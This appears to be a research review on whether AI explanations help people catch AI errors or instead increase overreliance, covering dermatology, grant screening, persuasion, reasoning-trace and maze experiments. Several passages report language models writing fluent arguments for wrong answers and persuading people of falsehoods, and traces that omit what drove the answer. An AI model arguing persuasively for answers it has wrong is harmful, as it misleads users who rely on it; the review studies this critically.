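Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how several AI explanations affected people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

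| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |

The similar images were photographs with the same label as the AI's prediction, so a wrong prediction of "melanoma" came with pictures of real melanomas. With both kinds of explanation, gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice were larger, as Bansal and colleagues had found, but the differences were small. Most of the loss on wrong advice came from the prediction alone, and the similar images added 2.4 points. Xu and colleagues report a significant extra loss only for another group, who read explanations from a language model.

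They also looked at "deferential" participants, who got every answer wrong when the AI was wrong. Without help, these people had been less accurate than everyone else (65.8 percent compared with 72.5 percent). The researchers conclude that those who most need help are the most easily misled. That may well be true, but the label is rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions, and a weak participant who would have misjudged both photographs anyway also counts as deferential.

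In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first choice was right in 11.5 percent of cases, and AI help raised that by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays. The doctors gained most from the bare prediction and least from a language model's explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant.

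In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) writes that the clinicians "caught AI errors". The figures support a weaker claim, because doctors who are right 11.5 percent of the time have few right answers to lose. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so if they were equally accurate on those cases, the 153 doctors together would have started with only about 44 right answers. Doctors could also follow wrong advice without becoming less accurate, by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI.

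Better evidence that training protects people comes from comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. The public did a different task, so any difference between them and the doctors could reflect the difficulty of the task rather than expertise.

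### Experts who gained from explanations

Some experts make better decisions with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached 79.9 percent accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanations. The overall gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations didn't improve accuracy, although they increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses.

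Explanations had a similarly modest effect when neurosurgeons read brain scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was too small to be significant.

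*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a much larger benefit among people doing tasks from their own jobs. In the manufacturing experiment, the median error rate of workers who saw heat maps was one fifth that of workers who saw only the AI's output. But heat maps did not help in the biased-model trial, even though they showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the body, so neither the format nor the user's expertise guarantees a benefit.

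The evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. The evidence that they do is clearest for lay people, but even there the effect is often small or uncertain. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown a model's workings became worse at catching its mistakes, while Alufaisan and colleagues found no such effect when they used rules as explanations.

### Does boredom produce the overreliance?

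Participants in these experiments often judge dozens of similar cases in a row, which few people would do with full attention. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* whether this routine causes the overreliance that researchers report.

The researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from a list of five, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. Some participants also saw highlighted words. They arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, to track overreliance over the course of the task. Some participants did all ten blocks in one sitting. The others got one block at a time, at least an hour apart, through links sent to their phones.

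Overreliance rose, with the share of people who followed the wrong prediction growing by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. People also sped up; in the single sitting, the estimated time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

Short sessions did not reduce overreliance, and on one measure it was higher. This is evidence against tedium as the cause, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been no less tedious. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, since 47 people across four groups were too few to settle it.

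Their objection applies mainly to how much overreliance an experiment finds. Tired participants follow more wrong advice with or without an explanation, so boredom alone should not produce a difference between the two groups unless tired people rely on explanations more than fresh people do. In the short sessions, overreliance rose over time among people who saw highlighted words and fell slightly among those who didn't. This hints at an interaction, though not one that favours short sessions, and the sample is too small to make much of it.

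Some of the experiments were also short. Bansal and colleagues' participants answered only 20 LSAT questions and still did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. Members of the public judged 12 photographs of skin, and the hospital clinicians saw six AI predictions. The objection is more serious for the study that used 50 beer reviews, and for any attempt to estimate from such studies how often a doctor with one difficult patient will accept a wrong diagnosis. It applies less to radiologists who read scans all day, because their work is also a long run of similar cases.

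## Do explanations written by language models have the same effect?

Explanations written by language models largely have the same effect. In most experiments, people followed a model's advice more often when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no better than when they saw only the answer. The main exception is a test with verbal reasoning questions, where explanations helped a great deal, even when the model was wrong.

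### A case for any answer

A heat map is calculated from the model that gave the advice, so it can look odd when the model is wrong. In the trial with deliberately biased models, the maps highlighted patients' bones. A language model's rationale may give no such clue, because the model can write a sensible paragraph for almost any answer. If the emergency doctor's software had suggested heart failure, its 150-word explanation would have supported that diagnosis and read just as smoothly.

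*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example from GPT-4. The task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. The first says that two young boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 defended the wrong label, "neutral", by arguing that the second sentence was accurate but not a comprehensive summary of the first. That is true, but a sentence can follow from another without summarizing all of it.

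Arguments for wrong answers also persuade people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which a language model tried to persuade people of an answer. In the first trials, people's average confidence in their own answer was 90 percent. The model persuaded them 82 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 60 percent when it argued for a falsehood. In the final trials, people's confidence started at 47 percent on average, and the model succeeded 81 percent of the time with the truth and 78 percent with a falsehood. Human persuaders succeeded less often with falsehoods, in 43 percent of first trials and 33 percent of final ones.

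A chatbot has an advantage over a fixed paragraph in persuading people because it can answer their objections. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 escalate their persuasion when users challenge them. Nearly all the experiments below used fixed text, so they may understate the effect of a chatbot that argues back.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

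*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition and decided which were good enough for the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a rationale.

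With either kind of AI help, screeners failed entries 9 percentage points more often. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 passed an entry or failed it on a factual criterion. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a matter of judgement, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners, though the researchers counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve, including its financial sponsors, as an expert.

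The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to override it, especially if the recommendation came with a rationale. The rationale may have given attentive screeners something to check, or screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

The versions of this paper differ on whether the screeners decided any better. A conference abstract (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) gives the paper a new title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The abstract reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than unaided screening across 3,002 decisions, and that rationales added no quality over bare recommendations. Wright (2026) quotes the latest version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*,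 an article for the trade site iStart. In that version, bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not.

The versions differ on whether an explained recommendation is better than no AI, but all report that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations, which is the comparison that matters here. The latest result may not show a difference between bare and explained recommendations, since bare ones can pass a significance test against no AI and explained ones miss it even when the two are too close to tell apart.

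The overall agreement rates are another reason for caution. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version, screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 about 75 percent of the time, whether they saw only its recommendation or a rationale as well. Screeners without AI help agreed with it 54 percent of the time, so the recommendation alone accounted for most of the increase. The rationale mainly changed which mistakes people made. Screeners who saw it accepted more of GPT-4's rejections, so they let through fewer weak entries but threw out more good ones.

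"Weak" and "good" here are the opinions of four human experts, since nobody knows yet which ventures will succeed. A screener who rejected an entry the panel liked was not necessarily wrong. According to Okoone, the researchers think rationales could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an organization may prefer to err on the side of caution.

In a working-paper abstract with the same title as the conference paper, Lane and Boussioux (2025) say that explanations increased reliance "under the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". But the three conditions differed in the AI's help, not in the load, so the experiment cannot show that the load caused the increase.

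### More persuasive prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rationales written to be more persuasive do more damage. Of the 320 people recruited online, half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70 percent of the time.

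A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The rest also saw a rationale, which the researchers asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationale appeared word by word to discourage participants from skipping it. Participants judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

Accuracy was about the same with all four displays, and neutral rationales raised adherence most. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall and adherence would keep rising as the text became more persuasive. Only the neutral rationales raised adherence significantly compared with the prediction alone. The persuasive style came close, while the extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people didn't find it convincing.

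Marusich also worked on the 2021 experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which if-then rules did not change how often participants followed the AI's advice on a similar income task. Prose may therefore persuade people where rules do not, though the two experiments used different models and participants.

Adherence to wrong predictions rose at least as much as adherence to right ones. This doesn't prove that people got worse at telling them apart. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, following both its right and wrong predictions one percentage point more often raises accuracy by only 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3), and an experiment of this size would miss a gain that small. The flat accuracy is therefore consistent with people simply agreeing more, and also with their judgement getting slightly worse.

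There were other signs that persuasive text may have done harm. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive rationales, even though timing started only once the full text had appeared. About 30 percent of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31 percent when they saw a neutral rationale, compared with 22.5 percent for persuasive rationales and 23.8 percent for extremely persuasive ones. The differences between these percentages were not significant, and the researchers label all of these analyses exploratory.

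Rationales that put a calculation into words may work differently from those a model makes up freely. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who had a language model turn feature weights into short stories. People understood the AI's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw weights, but the stories did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

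### Puzzles and law-school questions

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself in fluent prose, and 37.5 percent when it showed a probability instead. Both numbers appear in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), but they are much less reliable than they seem.

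These results come from an experiment in which 100 university students each solved ten visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. They were split into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a rationale, a heat map, or a probability for every option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles, so each group with AI help faced only 80 wrong answers. The group with rationales corrected 13 of its 80, and the group with probabilities corrected 30. An answer counted as corrected only if the student chose the right panel.

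A test across the four AI displays gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The wrong answers also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those shown with rationales, and a specialized puzzle-solving network supplied those shown with probabilities, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of the paper, stated in its abstract that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". SmarterArticles reports that the researchers posted a revision on 18 August 2026 with a new title and without the word "persuasion". They now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task.

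The change of emphasis comes from their other main experiment, in which they gave 80 students ten LSAT questions of the kind Bansal and colleagues had used. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong, along with the rationales and probabilities. A fourth group saw the human-written arguments from Bansal and colleagues. The table gives percentages for the main displays in both experiments.

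| Task and display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with rationale | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| LSAT, with human-written argument | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| LSAT, with rationale | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

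On the LSAT questions, the model's rationales made students better at both following right advice and correcting wrong advice. Simply agreeing with the AI more often would not explain both improvements. Students who saw the rationales also scored higher than the AI's 60 percent, which students using the other displays did not. The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show complementary performance. Even with the best display, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

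This is the best result for written explanations so far, but each group had only 20 students, so the study should be repeated with more. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy as for corrected mistakes, which is unlikely for two different measures and may be a copying error. The gap in accuracy is probably real even if the statistic is wrong, because it is large and separate comparisons also favour the rationales over every other display.

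Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, but that readers have to translate the argument back into shapes when the task is a visual puzzle. The two experiments also used different models and explanations, so the task may not fully explain the different results.

### Confidence without accuracy

In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles in three steps, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent, while confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but not accuracy, which was 48.8 percent. These figures combine written rationales with heat maps, so the rise in confidence can't be attributed to written explanations alone.

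*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of the study, people who saw explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy.

Doctors may be an exception. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, primary care doctors were no more accurate with a language model's explanations than with the prediction alone, but DHInsights reports that the explanations made the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Accuracy scores do not measure this benefit, but a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order another test.

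### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers have found that it can leave out what led to the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead of the full trace.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested traces on people who could not easily check the answer. The study recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

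Each of the five groups saw either the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The table gives the results in percent. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other figures, which the researchers report.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
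| Answer only | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6 | 52.1 | 56.2 |
| Full trace | 76.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their results for the traces are better than this conclusion suggests. People who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and only 2 points more of the wrong ones.

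Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure of how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, was about 0.19 with the answer alone, 0.58 with the full trace and 0.54 with arguments for and against. The trace and the two-sided display therefore improved sensitivity about equally. Bias (c) stayed at about −0.19 with the two-sided display but moved to −0.42 with the trace, which means that people who read the trace were more willing to call any answer correct. The two-sided display is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

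The groups were too small to settle this. Each judged about a hundred wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. The two-sided display lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only about 6 points. The summaries, which are closest to what commercial chatbots show, made little difference. Participants rated traces and summaries the least helpful displays for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

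The layout of the steps may also affect how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The researchers had planted one error in some of the texts. People found the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, but 57.1 percent of the time when the model set out a plan first and then carried it out. Yet 26 percent of people named the plan format as their overall favourite, compared with 22 percent for plain steps.

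Lim and colleagues also stress false alarms, where people reported an error in sound reasoning. The rate was 7.7 percent for plain steps and 20.8 percent for a format that splits the problem into smaller ones, which participants had rated best for pinpointing errors. These percentages are weak evidence because they would fit just 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24. The gap in finding planted errors is more convincing, but participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and a busy user who wants an answer may not look for them at all.

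### Sources and evidence

A language model can also cite sources to support its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with general knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies in the explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. A reader can notice such inconsistencies without knowing the answer.

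However, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. They suspect that the benefit came mostly from the sources' good reputation, since Kim and colleagues had picked links with correct, high-quality information. A chatbot that cites poor sources might not have the same effect.

Warren and colleagues made the documents easier to reach by letting participants open them on the same screen. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with a language model's verdict (true or false), its confidence in that verdict, and two documents. Some participants also read a rationale for the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

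Most people said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. But people who had an explanation used the documents less, and tended to turn to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time if readers can tell when an explanation is flawed. If a wrong verdict comes with a fluent explanation, though, they may see no reason to open the documents.

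People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while people who trusted it less relied on the documents. The experiment can't show whether trust led people to rely on the explanations or the explanations built trust.

In an early trial run, volunteers judged the claims themselves, with no time limit. They read the documents so closely that they often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Warren and colleagues then changed the task and added a five-minute limit per claim, partly to make people pay attention to the AI.

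## Why would an explanation make a wrong answer more convincing, and when does it expose the error?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing when people take it as a sign of competence and don't look at it closely. It exposes the error when people can easily check it and would recognize a mistake. Researchers disagree about which of these factors matters most. On the shortcut account, people trust any answer that comes with a reason, mostly out of habit. On the cost-benefit account, they check an answer when checking seems worth the effort. On the verifiability account, most explanations contain nothing people could use to check the answer.

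### Reasons with no content

If the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, an empty explanation should persuade them about as well as a real one, and they should accept more advice, both right and wrong. The obvious remedy would be cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept advice.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the best-known evidence, though it is much older than AI advice. Experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

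| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60 | 93 | 94 |
| Large favour | 24 | 24 | 42 |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour but made no difference for a large one. They concluded that people respond to the familiar pattern of a request plus a reason until agreeing takes some effort, and then start to consider the reason itself.

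The groups were small, and the main result was that 14 of 15 people agreed instead of 9 of 15. The study had still drawn 1,514 citations, some of them quite uncritical, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. In a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people's willingness to agree depended on the kind of reason they heard, so at least some of them were paying attention to it.

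Accepting AI advice is more like the small favour than the large one, because agreeing is usually easiest. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty reasons in a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations about calories and nutrients, and one saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

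Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten people given empty explanations and four of ten given real ones. On a five-point scale of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, the typical participant answered 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

With ten people per group, a gap of four to none would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise of the best result to anyone who took the recommendation, and some participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. The salad was not a wrong answer, so the experiment is evidence about trust and adherence, not overreliance.

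In other experiments, poor explanations made the AI less convincing. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

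A reanalysis of an older experiment with fake hotel reviews offers evidence for the shortcut account. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) calculated that highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the two margins of error overlap. Participants could have made both gains just by agreeing more often with the AI, which was far more accurate than they were. This is what we would expect if highlights work by looking like an explanation, but the figures don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

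### The feeling of understanding

People who read an explanation may still misjudge how much they have learned from it. Meyers, Budge and colleagues describe the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain a zipper or a speedometer in more depth than they can. Trying to give the explanation shows them that they overestimated their understanding.

Chromik, Buchner and colleagues tested for the same illusion in 40 supervised participants and 107 online workers who saw feature weights for individual predictions. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users felt they understood the model but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

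Simpler explanations may not solve this. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand. People read too much into these explanations and were overconfident in their interpretations. A user who feels that the matter is clear has less reason to look further. However, these studies are about understanding a model, not judging one answer, so they support the shortcut account only indirectly.

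### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking, often without noticing. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss. They reject the view that overreliance is an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

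Their framework has no equation, but in a simplified form, a user checks the AI's answer when

(1 − a) × d × L > c

Here a is how accurate the user believes the AI to be, d is the chance that checking reveals an existing error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L.

Suppose a user believes the AI is right 90 percent of the time, expects to find half of its errors by checking, and would lose 100 points by accepting a wrong answer. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points. If checking takes 8 points of effort, the user accepts the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 4 points makes checking worthwhile.

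But the explanation may also make the AI seem more reliable. If it raises the believed accuracy to 97 percent, checking is worth only 1.5 points, and the user again stops checking. When checking takes 4 points of effort, the user stops once the believed accuracy passes 92 percent, so a small gain in trust can cancel a large saving in effort. Higher stakes give the user more reason to keep checking. If a wrong answer loses 1,000 points, checking is still worth 15 points at a believed accuracy of 97 percent.

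The formula leaves out the risk that a user who checks will reject a right answer, and the option of ignoring the AI and solving the problem alone.

Several findings fit the idea that people check an AI's advice less when they believe it is accurate. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) suggests that users who think an AI is generally reliable see little point in reading its explanations. The used-car buyers in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues overrode wrong advice less often when they saw two matching verdicts. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations and sources each made people less willing to ask a chatbot follow-up questions.

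### Paths through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

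| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not detectably in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, of whom 170 were new | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| How obvious the path made the error | 286, of whom 31 were new | Overreliance fell to zero with the most obvious design |
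| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. In hard mazes, the path reduced overreliance in both the first experiment and the bonus experiment, which makes this the researchers' most solid finding. In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the path also made people more accurate in hard mazes. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

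The written directions listed every turn ("left, left, up, right"). They contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to match each word to a square. People who got them followed about as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation. In the design that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no participant accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is encouraging, but only 15 people saw that version, so the estimate is imprecise.

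These are good experiments because the researchers changed effort and reward directly instead of inferring them from questionnaires. They also tried to keep trust constant by not telling participants how accurate the AI was, always calling its answers "suggestions", and giving no feedback during the main task. This made sense for studying effort, but it gave explanations little chance to do harm by making the AI seem more reliable.

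The explanations were also unusually good, showing a correct path for every right answer and a visible mistake for every wrong one. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a loan decision do that, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend to high-stakes work.

*Guided By AI* (2024) offers some support from a less artificial task. People exploring data used 57 percent of an AI's suggestions on a hard task and 50 percent on an easy one. Of the suggestions they accepted, 2.97 percent were irrelevant on the hard task and 1.45 percent on the easy one. But the AI was also less accurate on the hard task, so people had more bad suggestions to accept.

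### Whether the explanation settles the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In a maze, a highlighted path does this by turning a long search into a short check. They compare mazes to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are thought to be slow to find but are quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no connected points match can take very long, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection in turn.

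The format of an explanation matters less than what it proves. Fok and Weld compare two examples of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't establish that a review is positive, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. For a single decision, it also doesn't matter much whether the explanation describes what the model really computed, because an argument made up afterwards is still useful if the reader can check it.

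Fok and Weld argue that explanations of a model's workings rarely expose errors. The AI may reach a wrong answer for a reason that looks sensible, as with the film review, and users may reject a right answer because the AI's reason for it looks silly. Even a user who correctly spots a bad explanation has to solve the problem from scratch.

They support their account with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, where they judged that it did not, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

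This match calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already available, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of judgement. They put the human-written arguments for LSAT questions among those that don't allow it. Yet in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's arguments for the same kind of question helped students correct far more of its mistakes. Either the account is wrong about that task, or whether an argument allows verification depends on how good it is. In the second case, researchers need to measure verifiability before the experiment.

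Guo and colleagues raise a theoretical objection by proving that a perfect reasoner who already has the facts of a case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Any benefit must therefore come from helping imperfect reasoners use facts they already have. An explanation might do that without proving anything, for instance by drawing attention to a part of the text the reader would have skipped.

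That is a fair objection to the word "only" in Fok and Weld's claim, but the random highlights are weak support for it, since they may just have made people agree more with a model that was more accurate than they were. Guo and colleagues' framework is more useful for explaining failures. They reanalysed the book and beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used and found that the explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out from the text.

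### Easy and hard decisions

Difficulty matters in all of these accounts, but Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance often leave it out. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied it directly, giving 200 people the task from the earlier study of boredom, picking professions from short biographies. Participants judged some biographies alone, then others with an AI's prediction, which was right about 74 percent of the time. 97 of the participants also saw influential words highlighted.

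The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI. If s is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (s − 0.2) / 0.8

where 0.2 is the lowest share possible with five professions to choose from. A biography on which 84 percent agree scores 0.2, and one on which 52 percent agree scores 0.6. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

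On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. The advantage shrank as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones people who saw highlights tended to accept more. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They now think that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the explanation with.

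The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The change in the effect with difficulty was only just significant (p = .039). It was not significant for whether people chose the right profession (p = .118), and there was no significant benefit within the easy, medium or hard groups.

The result is compatible with the maze experiments, where explanations helped only with the hard cases, because "hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze has one clear answer but takes longer to solve, so checking it without help takes more effort. A highlighted path reduces that effort. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one but fits several professions, so checking is less likely to reveal the error. If that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example of the formula, checking is worth 1 point instead of 5, and a clearer display won't help much.

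Many difficult medical decisions require doctors both to find the relevant information and to know how to interpret it. An explanation that directs a doctor to the right part of a long patient record saves effort, but it can't help a doctor who doesn't know what heart failure looks like on an X-ray. Fok and Weld give a highlight outside the lung as an example of a flaw that should raise concern. Clinicians in the hospital trial saw something similar but didn't clearly benefit from it.

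### Where the accounts disagree

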